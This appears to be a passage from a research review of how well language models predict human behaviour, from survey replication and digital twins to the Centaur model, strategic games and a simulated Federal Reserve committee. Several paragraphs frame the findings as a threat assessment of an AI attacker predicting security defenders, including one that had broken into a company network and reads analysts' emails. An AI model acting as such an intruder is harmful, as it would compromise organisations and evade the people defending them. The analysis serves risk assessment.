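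It replicated only 47% of the 138 interaction effects, where the influence of one thing depends on another. For example, a promise to spend the road charge on buses might win over people who live near a bus route and annoy everyone else. *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas for Replication* (2024) reports an even wider gap for experiments on the effects of media, with simulated participants reproducing 84 of 111 main effects, also 76%, but only 27% of the interactions. Interactions are harder to replicate with real people too, since detecting them takes larger samples, so the models may account for only part of the gap. Still, predicting how a particular group will respond under particular conditions requires getting interactions right.

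The more serious problem in Cui and colleagues' results is that GPT-4 produced a significant effect 72% of the time when the original researchers had found none. Suppose a council has 100 ideas for leaflets, of which 50 work and 50 don't. At these rates, the simulation would show an effect for 38 of the leaflets that work and 36 of those that don't. A leaflet that passed the test would have a 51% chance of working (38 out of 74), compared with 50% before the test.

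This calculation may be a little too pessimistic, because some of the original experiments probably had too few participants to detect a real but small effect. It also leaves out the size of the simulated effects, which could still help separate good leaflets from useless ones. But a replication rate of 76% means little without the false alarm rate.

Newer models did not solve the problem. The team later published an expanded version of its study, which tested GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 on 156 experiments. According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua pioneers a paradigm in AI-driven social sciences study*, the models replicated between 73% and 81% of main effects, but also found significant effects in 68% to 83% of the cases where people had shown none. Replication rates fell sharply on sensitive subjects such as race and gender, where the models chose ethically safe answers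 even after the researchers told them to ignore social norms.

Li Ning, who led the team, suggests that the simulated effects are too large because people are distracted and differ from one another, while a thousand simulated participants are one model answering a thousand times. Psychologists often measure an effect by dividing the difference between two groups by the spread of answers within them. Suppose a leaflet raises support by half a point on a ten-point scale. If people's answers have a standard deviation of 2.5, the effect is 0.2, which is small. If the simulated answers have a standard deviation of 0.5, the same half point gives an effect of 1, which is very large. The narrow range of simulated opinion, which also makes simulated polls misleading, therefore makes effects in simulated experiments look larger than they are.

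The training data may also contribute. Published effects tend to shrink when other researchers repeat the experiment, so a model trained on the published literature would predict effects that are too large. That can't be the whole explanation, because in the first version of Cui and colleagues' paper, most of GPT-4's effects were larger than the published ones. Only 19% of its confidence intervals, the ranges of plausible values around each estimate, contained the original effect.

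Published findings are also an imperfect standard because many of them are wrong. Wong and Maier, in *Human vs. Large Language Model-Based Sampling*, compared simulations with Many Labs 2, a project that repeated well-known psychology experiments with new participants. In their pilot, models agreed with the repeated experiments in 37.5% of the studies when they answered as people with varied personas, and in 7.7% without personas. With personas, agreement was 55.6% for findings that had held up on repetition and 14.3% for those that had not. The pilot covers only selected studies, so these percentages could change a lot in the full version.

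Wong and Maier tested something different from Ashokkumar and colleagues, which may explain why their results seem hard to reconcile. Wong and Maier required the simulation to agree with people about whether each effect was significant, and a model that exaggerates effects or gives nearly identical answers will often fail that test. A correlation can be high even when a model exaggerates effects. The *Nature* study's experiments were also preregistered, so its strong correlation can't come from matching a biased literature. It is therefore better evidence than the replication studies that models rank effects well, but the replication studies better support the conclusion that nobody should use a simulation to decide whether an effect exists.

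### How new were the experiments?

All of these tests involved predicting responses to something the participants hadn't seen before. In the unpublished studies of the *Nature* archive, GPT-4 hadn't seen the results either, but it had surely read a great deal about similar messages. Americans have argued about vaccines, taxes and immigration for decades, in text that also records which arguments persuaded whom. A new leaflet on one of these subjects is therefore a new example of a familiar kind of message.

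A model can mispredict people's responses when a new question resembles a familiar one but means something different. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) made small changes to the wording of test items that greatly changed their meaning. Suppose one version of a survey asks whether it is fair to fine drivers who dodged the road charge, and another asks about drivers who paid it. People would notice the difference and answer accordingly, but a model that relies on the similar wording might not. After such changes, Schröder and colleagues found notable gaps between people's answers and the models', even with Centaur, a model with extra training on people's responses in psychology experiments. They conclude that researchers need to check a model against people for every new application.

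That advice conflicts with common practice. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), a review of how researchers justify simulated participants, describes how some show that a model does well in one setting and then treat it as interchangeable with people in a related one. Whether this works depends on how similar the two settings are, and a good score in the first doesn't show how similar they are.

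Some evidence suggests that models can generalize further with additional training. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, trained models on 2.9 million individual responses from 210 experiments. On studies left out of the training, the predictions of their best model, which is fairly small, became 36% better aligned with people's answers. A developer would have to do this kind of training before freezing the model, and would need many past experiments on the people whose behavior is being predicted. Social scientists have built up such a collection for survey participants but not for defenders.

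The GPT-4 generation is now more than three years old, and current models would probably rank effects better. The gains from GPT-3.5 onward suggest this, although they were already slowing in Chen and colleagues' tests, where GPT-4o beat GPT-4 Turbo by only two points. But better models would not change what the experiments measured. Participants in the *Nature* study's survey experiments read a short text and answered some questions, usually alone and with nothing at stake. The results are averaged over many people, so individual quirks mostly cancel out.

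The participants also did not know that anyone was predicting their answers, and had no reason to care. The people who received the asthma leaflet did not wonder whether a model had picked it from fifty drafts for its likely effect on them. A security team that suspected an urgent email had been picked this way could ignore the wording and phone the supposed sender.

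## Can models predict what a particular person will do?

Language models predict what a particular person will do much less accurately than they predict a group's average. They do best when they are given a lot of information about the person and the question is closely related to it. On unfamiliar questions, giving a model hundreds of facts about someone has improved its predictions little over giving it just the person's age, income and politics.

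### Why averages are easier

Suppose four residents rate the road charge 2, 4, 6 and 8 out of 10, and a model predicts 4, 2, 8 and 6. The real and predicted averages are both 5 because the errors cancel out, and the spread is also the same. But each prediction is off by 2 points, which is no better on average than predicting 5 for everyone (off by 3, 1, 1 and 3).

Errors canceled out like this in Verasight's first test of simulated respondents. Morris and colleagues report that the model's estimate of national approval of President Trump was off by only about four points, even though it predicted approval for about 20% of the real people who disapproved of him. If 55 of every 100 people disapproved, the model would have misclassified 11 of them as approving, so mistakes in the other direction must have offset most of these errors.

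This problem is easy to miss because many measures of individual accuracy give a model credit for predicting the average answer. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) reviewed 52 studies that used simulated answers. Only six compared the predictions with each participant's answers to several questions, and none of those reported how accurate it would have been to predict the average answer for everyone.

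### What does 85% mean?

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known attempt to simulate particular people. An AI interviewer spoke with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, following a script and adding its own follow-up questions. A language model then read each person's transcript and answered as that person on the General Social Survey, a long-running academic survey. The participants took the survey themselves twice, two weeks apart, and the model reproduced their answers 85% as accurately as they reproduced their own.

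The 85% figure is the model's accuracy divided by the rate at which people repeated their own answers, not the share of answers the model got right. A revision from November 2026 reran the simulations with Claude Opus 5.5. People repeated 79.5% of their own answers, and Opus 5.5, given the interviews, was right 69.4% of the time, a ratio of 87%. Two years of progress in language models seem to have changed this result very little.

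The ratio also makes simple rules look good. Always guessing the most common answer to each question would be right 59.3% of the time, which is 75% on the ratio scale. With the interview, the model closed about half the gap between that rule and people's own consistency (10.1 of 20.2 points). This is a substantial gain, and much more than demographics provided, since a model given only facts such as age, race and gender scored 60.4%.

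Some of the gain came from finding answers stated in the interviews. This was possible for about one in ten of the survey questions, even though the researchers had removed 27 questions that duplicated the interview script. For about four in ten more, the transcript contained evidence the model could reason from. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. The person's manner of speaking mattered little, since the model scored 68.7% with a bullet-point summary of the facts. Accuracy was still 67.1% after the researchers deleted a random 80% of each transcript.

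Several members of the team have since founded or taken stakes in companies that simulate people, though they designed the study and did the first analysis before those companies existed. The interviews remain private, so outsiders can't check them.

### Digital twins on new questions

A digital twin is a model that has detailed information about one real person and answers as that person. In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) created a public dataset for building digital twins. They asked 2,058 Americans 500 questions about their personality, reasoning ability, finances and much else, and held back some of the answers to test the twins. The score gave partial credit for near misses, so a twin that answered 6 on a seven-point scale when the person had answered 5 got 83% on that question. The twins averaged 71.7%, compared with 59.2% for random guessing and 81.7% for people answering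 the same questions again a few weeks later.

The twins often answered more accurately and sensibly than the people they simulated. When asked how many African countries belong to the United Nations, 98.8% of the twins answered correctly. About 45% of the people refused a hypothetical vaccine that would halve their risk of death but could itself kill them, compared with 4% of the twins.

The follow-up study used stronger baselines than random guessing. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, invited the same participants to take part in 19 new studies, with 164 preregistered outcomes such as whether they would share an article or apply for a job. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, twins with the full profile scored 0.748. Twins with only 14 demographic facts scored 0.746, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The same model with no information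 about the person scored 0.734.

The full profiles helped more with predicting how people differed from one another. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people with similar demographics who rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model given only demographics might predict 3 for both, while a model given full profiles might predict 3 and 5. Every prediction is off by one point, but only the predictions from full profiles put the two people in the right order.

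To measure this, Peng and colleagues calculated the correlation between the twins' answers and the people's separately for each outcome. It averaged 0.20 when the twins were given full profiles, 0.145 with demographics and 0.08 with no personal information. A correlation of 0.20 is weak. If the answers follow a bell curve, twins at that level would rank two randomly chosen people correctly about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did no better.

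Ahn and colleagues reanalyzed these results and three other datasets. In all four, predicting that each person would give the average answer beat the language model, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. This baseline needs other people's answers to the same question, which a forecaster facing a new question won't have. But the comparison shows that the models' accuracy in these tests is not evidence that they could predict how one person's answers would differ from another's.

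Ahn and colleagues tested whether differences between people are mostly unpredictable noise, using the questions that the Twin-2K-500 participants had answered twice. About 61% of the variation around the average answer was stable from one occasion to the next, and the twins explained only about 5% of the variation. Most of the stable part was specific to one person and one question. For example, a resident who supports most council policies may hate this road charge because her mother lives on the other side of the boundary. The twins recovered about a tenth of this specific part, while people's own earlier answers to the same question recovered 58%.

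### When personal information helps

The results so far seem to conflict, since personal information made a large difference in Park and colleagues' study and almost none in the mega-study.

| What the model knew about the person | General Social Survey answers matched | Closeness to the person's answers in 19 new studies | Correlation in the new studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 59.3% (most common answer) | 0.734 | 0.08 |
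| Demographics | 60.4% | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Past survey answers | 69.3% | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| Interview | 69.4% | not tested | not tested |
| Interview and past answers | 72.8% | not tested | not tested |

One reason is that the General Social Survey column counts exact matches, while the closeness score gives partial credit, which rewards cautious predictions near the middle of the scale. The more important reason is probably how closely the questions related to the information in the profile. Someone's past survey answers are very useful for predicting their other answers to the same survey, but less useful for predicting whether they would trust an algorithm to screen job applicants.

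Ahn and colleagues found a similar contrast within a single dataset. On ten questions about support for government policies, the specific part that the twins recovered accounted for 13.4% of the variation between people. On 29 questions on other topics, it accounted for 0.4%, even though people's answers to those questions were almost as stable. The profiles included party and ideology, which predict policy views well.

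Results from Germany also fit this explanation. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) used open-weight models to build twins of 500 people from a long-running household survey, then tested them on 183 other survey questions. The best correlation was 0.59, enough to rank two people correctly about 70% of the time. Accuracy rose as the models got more information about each person, but each addition helped less. Giving the models a person's raw answers worked better than giving them a written summary of the person.

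More information can also make predictions worse. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) found that more detailed profiles of 430 people reduced errors for models from OpenAI and Google but increased them for a model from Mistral. In another test, Verasight added people's voting history and their view of tariffs, and also used a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. Together, these changes improved predictions of people's midterm vote but worsened predictions of whether they approved of Trump.

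Further training has had mixed results. Ahn and colleagues found that two models captured less of what was specific to each person after being trained on human answers. Park and colleagues raised accuracy to 75.2% by training a model on other participants' interviews and their answers to the same questions it would be tested on. A developer could do this before freezing a model, but only for questions that many similar people had already answered.

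### Reactions to social media posts

In *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction*, Bojić, Felfernig and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can predict how people react to posts, which is closer to everyday behavior than the opinions surveys mostly ask about. They showed 56 posts to 1,511 people in Serbia, asked how each person would react, and had 27 models predict the reactions. The researchers wrote the posts, and they measured what people said they would do, not what they did on a real platform.

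When the only choices were "like" and "dislike", GPT-5.2 was right 67.0% of the time. Always guessing "like" would have been right 69.7% of the time, but it would never have identified a dislike. When the model predicted a dislike, it was right 47% of the time, whereas only 30% of cases picked at random would have been dislikes. The model therefore had some ability to predict who would dislike which posts.

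The model scored 0.29 on a measure where 0 means no skill and 1 is perfect. A conventional text classifier scored 0.36, helped by training on the same people's reactions to other posts. Adding attitudes and personality to the demographic profile changed the two best models' accuracy by less than 0.1 points. Accuracy was about 3 points higher when the profile covered the subject of the post. GPT-5.2 was less accurate on negative posts (61%) than on positive ones (72%).

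### People with little public record

A stranger trying to predict what a security analyst will do may find a job title, an employer and perhaps a conference talk. That is closer to the demographic profiles in these studies than to a two-hour interview, so the prediction will mostly describe a typical analyst. It could still be fairly accurate, because jobs restrict what people do. If the procedure is to disconnect an infected computer, most analysts will disconnect it, and a model trained on similar procedures can predict this without information about who is on duty. None of these studies tested people doing their jobs, so they don't show how accurate such predictions would be.

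Predicting the typical response is less useful when one unusual person can change the outcome. Suppose 20 analysts each independently have a 5% chance of investigating an odd login. A model that predicts "will ignore it" for every analyst will be correct about 95% of the time, but the chance that at least one analyst investigates is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰).

Senior officials leave more of a record, including speeches, interviews and formal decisions, but a large amount of text does not guarantee a good prediction. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) used models to predict people's answers to personality questionnaires from what those people had written, and most of the predictions stayed close to the population average. GPT-4 did better on some traits. In Ahn and colleagues' data, people's earlier answers to the same question were by far the best predictor, so a regulator's last three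 rulings on similar cases are probably more useful than a large collection of speeches. The same would apply to simulating a committee member.

An attacker might also have information that isn't public. An AI that had broken into a company's network could read the analysts' emails and their notes on past incidents. Park and colleagues cite research in which a model used records of people's everyday computer use, collected with their consent, to predict their later behavior accurately. A frozen model could use such records by reading them in its prompt, as most of the twins did.

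But even detailed knowledge of how people describe themselves may not reveal what they will do when something is at stake. Park and colleagues' participants also played five economic games for real money. On a scale from 0 to 1, simulations given both the interview and the survey answers differed from people's actual choices by 0.29 on average. Predictions that everyone would make the average choice were off by 0.28. When participants played again, their choices differed from their earlier ones by 0.21.

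## Can models predict choices in decision tasks and games?

A language model given extra training on records of psychology experiments can predict people's next choices in similar experiments better than the models psychologists designed for the purpose. Much of this advantage comes from having the person's latest choices as input, and the same model is less reliable when it has to play a whole game by itself. Ordinary chat models imitate people badly in strategic games, but giving them a description of how people reason helps considerably, even in games that nobody has played before.

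### How Centaur works

Many psychology experiments are simple games. A participant might choose between two slot machines a hundred times, working out from the payouts which is better. Psychologists usually write a separate mathematical model for each kind of task. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) tried to cover all these tasks with a single language model called Centaur.

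The team collected 160 experiments in which 60,092 people had made about 10.7 million choices. They rewrote each person's session as text, including the instructions, every choice and its result. They then trained Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, to predict the choices. They left the original weights unchanged and trained only a small set of added weights, equal to 0.15% of the total. Training penalized only errors in predicting people's choices, and took about five days on one graphics processor.

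For the first test, the team held back 10% of the participants in each experiment. Centaur received a person's session up to a given choice and assigned a probability to each option. The paper's scores imply that Centaur assigned the chosen option a geometric mean probability of 0.64, compared with 0.57 for the psychologists' models and 0.56 for Llama without the extra training. Centaur beat the psychologists' models in every experiment but one.

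The other tests changed the task as well as the people. The table converts the paper's scores in the same way.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Psychologists' model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar tasks | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Familiar game, new story | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Three slot machines instead of two | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| Logical reasoning questions | 0.19 | 0.15 | none |

In the second test, players searched for treasure on flying carpets instead of spaceships, but the structure of the game was the same. In the third, the psychologists' model did little better than guessing (0.33), because the team had set its parameters using a game with two machines. Centaur had an easier task, since its training data included games with two machines and games with more than three. The logical reasoning test differed most from the training data, which had no experiments of that kind.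 Centaur also beat Llama on six other types of task, including moral dilemmas and economic games, though the difference on one could be due to chance.

These results show that Centaur can recognize a familiar game in a new setting, but Schröder and colleagues found that it does worse when familiar wording takes on a new meaning.

### Predicting people and predicting machines

Binz and colleagues also put Centaur in the role of a participant in an earlier experiment, in which people watched others play four economic games and predicted their moves. Some of the players were real people and others were artificial. The New York Times (2025) describes the artificial players' moves as coming from a statistical equation, but their overall statistics matched those of the people. Centaur predicted the human players correctly 64% of the time and the artificial ones 35% of the time.

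The original participants had also found the artificial players harder to predict, probably because people interpret each other's moves by guessing at motives. Someone who was greedy in the first game will probably be greedy in the next, but a player controlled by an equation may not be consistent in this way.

A model that predicts an opponent's actions from what a person would want may be wrong if the opponent also uses AI. Suppose a company's software locks accounts automatically, while its staff decide whether to call the police. An AI attacker using this method may predict the staff's decision correctly but not the software's response.

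But the 35% figure doesn't show that language models are bad at predicting machines. Binz and colleagues trained Centaur to answer as people do, mistakes included, so a low score on the artificial players was a success by their standard. They also don't report what random guessing would have scored. If each move had only two options, 35% would be worse than chance. The artificial players were also much simpler than a modern AI system. A language model might predict another language model quite well, especially a copy of itself, and an attacker that obtained the defenders' software could run it to see what it does. A safer conclusion is that accuracy at predicting people is weak evidence of accuracy at predicting machines, so researchers would have to test the two separately.

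### Does Centaur follow the task or the pattern of choices?

In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu (2025) argue that much of Centaur's advantage over psychologists' models comes from patterns in participants' earlier choices, such as repetition. If a participant has pressed the J key eight times in a row, you can predict the ninth press fairly well without knowing the game. On some tasks, Centaur beat the psychologists' models even when it wasn't given the task. On others, it did worse than those models once the history of choices was removed.

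Liu and Ding (2026), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested Centaur on three altered versions of the four tasks on which it had predicted people best. One version had no instructions, one had only the choices, and one replaced the instructions with an order to always choose J. Centaur still beat the psychologists' models on all four tasks when only the instructions were removed or replaced, and on two when only the choices remained. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues and does not truly understand the instructions.

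That conclusion is a little too strong. Centaur predicted significantly better with the original text than with any of the altered versions, so it must have used the rest of the text to some extent. The result with the false instruction is also hard to interpret, because the transcript still contained the choices of a real person who had never received it. A good predictor would ignore an instruction to always press J after seeing the person press another key a dozen times. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who was not involved in either study, said in Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* that four tasks don't refute the wider program, but that the results shift the burden of proof to its supporters.

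Some of the best evidence for the critics is in the Centaur paper itself. For two experiments, one on gambles and one on choosing between money now and money later, Binz and colleagues estimated the noise ceiling, the highest score that the randomness in people's choices should allow. Centaur scored well above it because the ceiling treats each choice as independent, while Centaur could use the person's earlier choices. When the team had Centaur predict each choice without them, it only matched the psychologists' models, at roughly half the ceiling. In these two experiments, its whole advantage over those models seems to have come from using the earlier choices.

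Using past behavior is a legitimate way to predict people. A security team's actions in the last hour, for example, are good evidence of what it will do in the next. But an attacker could make such predictions only while it could observe the defenders, and they would be least helpful for anticipating the defenders' first response.

### Playing the game alone

A model can predict a player's next choice very well and still be unable to predict how a whole game will go. Suppose a player picks the left slot machine for 55 rounds, realizes that the right one has become better, and picks that one for the remaining 45. The rule "same as last time" correctly predicts 98 of the last 99 choices and misses only the switch. But a simulated player following that rule would never switch at all. Similarly, hourly forecasts that a security team still hasn't noticed a problem are correct until the hour when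 the team notices it.

Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, tested Centaur on a game like this. One machine paid out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the two swapped after round 50. Centaur predicted the next choice better than Llama did, but the choices came from a standard learning model, not from people. When Centaur played alone, relying only on its own earlier choices, it adapted weakly to the swap, and in some runs it kept picking the same machine to the end. Llama, without the extra training, adapted more like the standard learning model.

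Centaur made many more errors than people on a card-sorting test that was not in its training data. In this test, players have to discover a hidden rule and notice when it changes. A model designed for the test beat Centaur both at predicting the next choice and at playing alone.

The two teams disagree about the horizon task, in which people choose between two slot machines and know whether they have one choice left or six. People experiment more when they have six, because what they learn will be useful for longer. Binz and colleagues report that Centaur, playing alone, earned about as much as people (54.1 points on average against 52.8) and experimented to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues found that it did not experiment more with six choices left than with one. Differences in what the teams measured may explain part of the conflict, since players can earn similar totals in different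 ways, but probably not all of it, because both teams looked at how Centaur experimented.

Other critics object that Centaur lacks human limits. They found that it could recall far more digits than people can and respond with superhuman reaction times (O'Grady, 2025, in *Science*). *Centaur: A model without a theory* adds that it behaves in wildly implausible ways when given absurd instructions, and that predicting behavior is different from explaining it. Marcel Binz agreed in *The New York Times* that Centaur does not yet offer a new theory of the mind. An attacker wouldn't need a theory, but a model without human limits could mislead it, because a simulated analyst who remembers every line of a log will notice things that a tired human analyst would miss.

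*Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a reply from Centaur's creators. Three of its authors worked on Centaur, and one, Younes Strittmatter, helped write the critique by Namazova and colleagues. Jagadish and colleagues accept that Centaur differs from people in some respects, but argue that it can still help researchers choose between theories. To test this, they had an AI system design experiments, run them on Centaur and revise its theories for 25 rounds, without any human participants.

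They then checked the results against ten experiments in which real people chose between two products on the basis of several ratings. The best theory from the simulation was off by about 14 percentage points in predicting the share of people who chose a product (calculated from the paper's squared errors). One of the two starting theories, that people follow the most reliable rating on which the products differ, was off by about 33 points. The other, that people choose the product that wins on more ratings, was off by about 40. Theories that the same system had developed from the ten human experiments themselves were off by about 13 points, so the simulated data led to a theory almost as accurate as those developed from human data.

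Jagadish and colleagues suggest three reasons why this worked. The task was similar to ones in Centaur's training data, players received no feedback, and each choice was independent of the last. They recommend switching to human participants when an experiment moves far from the training data. An attack on a company would probably meet none of these conditions, since defenders see the results of their actions and each decision depends on earlier ones.

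### Do models expect people to be too rational?

Most people who want a prediction will ask an ordinary chat model rather than one like Centaur, and ordinary chat models can overestimate how rationally people choose. Suppose people can have $1,000 for certain or a 50% chance of $2,500. The gamble is worth $1,250 on average, so a model that predicts whichever choice has the higher average payoff will predict that people gamble, even though many would take the $1,000.

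The digital twins described in the previous section showed this tendency when nearly all of them accepted a hypothetical vaccine that many people refused. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models, especially larger ones, make highly rational decisions and that models are more alike than people are, which may help explain the tendency. The finding concerns models' own decisions rather than their predictions of other people's, but a model told to act as a person may still decide the way it normally does.

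In the tests by Shapira and colleagues described at the start, post-training made predictions worse in games with many rounds but better on simple lotteries. Responding to an attack is more like a game with many rounds than a lottery. A model that predicts rational responses might fail to predict that an operator will leave a compromised system running because shutting it down would mean admitting a mistake.

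### The 11-20 game

Being rational isn't enough to do well in a game if the other players aren't. In a game that the economists Arad and Rubinstein published in 2012, two players each ask for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20, without knowing the other's request. Each receives the amount they asked for, plus a bonus of 20 shekels if they asked for exactly one less than the other player.

The safe choice is 20. But if you expect the other player to ask for 20, your best choice is 19, which pays 39 with the bonus. If you expect them to ask for 19, your best choice is 18, and so on. Economists call players who ask for 20 level-0 thinkers, those who ask for 19 level-1 thinkers, and so on.

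In a game-theoretic equilibrium, no player could do better by changing strategy. In this game's equilibrium, players mix requests from 15 to 20 in proportions that make each request worth 20 shekels on average. For example, if 5% of players ask for 20, then asking for 19 earns 19 shekels plus a 5% chance of 20 more, for an average of 20. *General Social Agents* (Manning and Horton, 2025) reports the equilibrium alongside the choices of the 108 students who played the original game. The last column of the table is calculated from the students' choices.

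| Request | Equilibrium | Students | Average earnings against the students |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 6% | 20.0 |
| 19 | 10% | 12% | 20.2 |
| 18 | 15% | 30% | 20.4 |
| 17 | 20% | 32% | 23.0 |
| 16 | 25% | 6% | 22.4 |
| 15 | 25% | 1% | 16.2 |
| 11 to 14 | 0% | 13% | 14.2 or less |

Most students thought two or three steps ahead and stopped. The best reply to them is therefore 17.

Manning and Horton had GPT-4o play the game 1,000 times without further instructions, and it asked for 19 in 87% of them. Someone who used those plays to predict the students' requests would ask for 18 and expect to earn about 35 shekels (18 + 0.87 × 20). Against the real students, they would earn 20.4 on average, barely more than the 20 guaranteed by asking for 20.

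GPT-4o thought only one step ahead nearly every time, while most of the students thought further ahead, so its mistake was not an excess of rationality. Manning and Horton cite earlier research in which other language models also chose 19, even after the researchers gave them varied demographic profiles or trained them further. Demographic details such as a player's age and occupation reveal very little about how many steps ahead the player thinks.

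### Games nobody has played before

Manning and Horton then wrote ten instructions for GPT-4o based on the theory of levels, such as "You vary between a 1, 2, and 3-level thinker", and looked for the mixture whose requests best matched the students'. That instruction got about 47% of the weight, and one covering levels 0 to 5 got 34%. Most of the rest went to instructions to pick low numbers at random or take the safe amount. The instruction "You are Homo Economicus", the perfectly rational person of economic theory, got no weight. On a measure of mismatch where 0 is a perfect match, the mixture scored 0.3, compared with 2.7 for GPT-4o without instructions.

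A close match to the data used for fitting is weak evidence that a model will predict choices in new games. For comparison, the researchers fitted a mixture of players who each always pick one number, such as 17 or 18, and it matched the students' choices perfectly. They then tested this mixture and the one based on levels on two variants of the game with different payoffs, in which real students had moved toward 19 and 20. The fixed-number mixture couldn't adjust and did worse than GPT-4o without instructions. The mixture based on levels shifted as the students had, reducing the mismatch by 84% on one variant and 71% on the other. Mixtures of historical figures and of Myers-Briggs personality types matched the students poorly even in the original game.

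The final test used games that were almost certainly not in GPT-4o's training data. Manning and Horton varied the range of numbers, the size of the bonus and the rule for winning it, which produced 883,320 games. Players compete in some of these games, and in others both can win the bonus. They drew 1,500 games at random and had 4,500 people play one each. The level-based mixture, which Manning and Horton had fixed months earlier, assigned 1.54 times as much probability to people's actual choices as GPT-4o did without instructions. If GPT-4o alone gave a choice 10%, the mixture would typically give it about 15%.

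The mixture also assigned people's choices 1.38 times as much probability as the equilibrium did, and 1.48 times as much as a standard behavioral model in which some players choose at random and others reason one or more steps beyond them. These ratios imply that GPT-4o without instructions was no better than the behavioral model and slightly worse than the equilibrium. Its general knowledge of people was useful only when it had instructions about what to look for.

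The method works entirely through the prompt, so it can be used with a frozen model. It did need a theory that fits the situation and some real choices from a related one. For the 11-20 game, choices from about a hundred students were enough. An attacker would need a comparable theory of how defenders reason and records of how similar teams have responded.

The 1,500 games were also similar, since they all asked for a single number and had rules that fit in a paragraph. Leaders in a crisis game have far more options. Because each person played only once, the games measured first reactions. *Cognitive Models in Cybersecurity* found in experiments that opponents become harder to predict when they know a program is predicting them.

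## Can models forecast what committees, legislatures and agencies will decide?

Language models can forecast some institutional decisions well, mostly when the institution meets on a known date and chooses from a short list of options. In the best-studied case, a simulation of the US central bank's rate-setting committee matched about nine in ten past decisions. But for meetings after the model's training data ended, the simulation lost nearly all of its advantage over always predicting no change.

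### Rules, routines and bargaining

An institution can be easier to predict than a person because rules limit what it can do and when. In the road-charge example, the law may require the council to publish a draft, take comments for six weeks and then vote in public. A model trained on the minutes of many councils can learn this sequence and safely predict that the charge will not start next Monday. Majority voting also makes the decision easier to predict, since a forecast that is wrong about one councillor is often still right about the result.

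Much of a decision can still be made in private. Suppose the mayor needs one more vote, and a councillor offers hers in return for a new library. The minutes will record her vote but not the deal. If the mayor loses the next election, ten years of precedent may also become a poor guide to later decisions.

In *Essence of Decision*, a 1971 book on the Cuban missile crisis, the political scientist Graham Allison set out three models of how governments decide. The rational actor model treats a government as one person choosing the best means to its goals. The organizational process model explains decisions by the routines of the agencies involved. Soviet crews in Cuba, for example, laid out their missile sites just as they did at home, which helped American analysts recognize the sites in photographs. The governmental politics model explains a decision as the result of bargaining among officials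 with different goals and unequal power.

A language model can learn a lot about an institution's goals and routines from public documents, but less about bargaining, because less of it is recorded publicly. It should therefore predict decisions best when goals and routines determine the outcome.

### A simulated Federal Reserve

The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) sets the main interest rate of the Federal Reserve, or Fed, the US central bank. It normally has 12 voting members and eight scheduled meetings a year, where it raises, cuts or holds the rate. In *FOMC In Silico*, Kazinnik and Sinclair (2026) had GPT-4o play every member at 218 meetings from February 2000 to June 2026.

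Each simulated member received a biography, the economic data available at the time, and the actual rate and statement from the previous meeting. Each member first recommended a rate privately. The members then discussed the economy, heard a summary from the simulated chair and named the rate they now favored. The chair then proposed a rate, which took effect unless a majority voted against it. If a majority did, the outcome was the median of the members' preferred rates.

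The table compares the results with those of simpler methods. Errors are in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point, and the Fed usually changes its rate in steps of 25. The Taylor rule is a formula that calculates a rate from inflation and the strength of the economy.

| Method | Average error, all meetings | Hikes, cuts and holds right | Average error, 74 meetings with a change |
|---|---|---|---|
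| Simulated committee | 8.3 | 90.8% | 12.8 |
| Same opinions, no discussion | 7.5 | 93.1% | 13.6 |
| "No change" | 12.6 | 66.1% | 37.0 |
| Taylor rule | 39.6 | 28.4% | 35.0 |

Always predicting "no change" does fairly well because the Fed left the rate alone at 144 of the 218 meetings. The simulated committee did better by correctly predicting the direction of 68 of the Fed's 74 rate changes, though it also predicted 14 changes that didn't happen. It often underestimated large moves, and in 2022 it raised the rate by about 50 basis points when the Fed was raising it by 75.

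The discussion did not improve accuracy. When Kazinnik and Sinclair instead fed the members' private opinions into a mathematical voting model (second row of the table), the forecasts were slightly better overall. Removing parts of the discussion raised simulated dissent by about 40%, so talking made the members agree more. In Allison's terms, the simulation seems to have captured the Fed's routine response to economic data, but there is little sign that it captured bargaining.

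Real bargaining at the Fed is hard to see because members usually settle on the chair's proposal in private before the meeting. The public vote therefore shows little about who persuaded whom. In a 2025 draft of the paper, Kazinnik and Sinclair note that fewer than 6% of the votes cast between 1978 and 2023 were dissents.

### Had the model already read the answers?

When Kazinnik and Sinclair asked GPT-4o to recall the Fed's decision at each meeting without giving it any economic data, it correctly stated the rate change for 97.2% of the meetings. They argue that the simulation did not rely on this recall, since nine of the simulation's ten largest errors came at meetings that GPT-4o recalled correctly. The average error was also similar for the 196 meetings before the model's training data ended in October 2023 (8.2 basis points) and the 22 meetings after (9.1).

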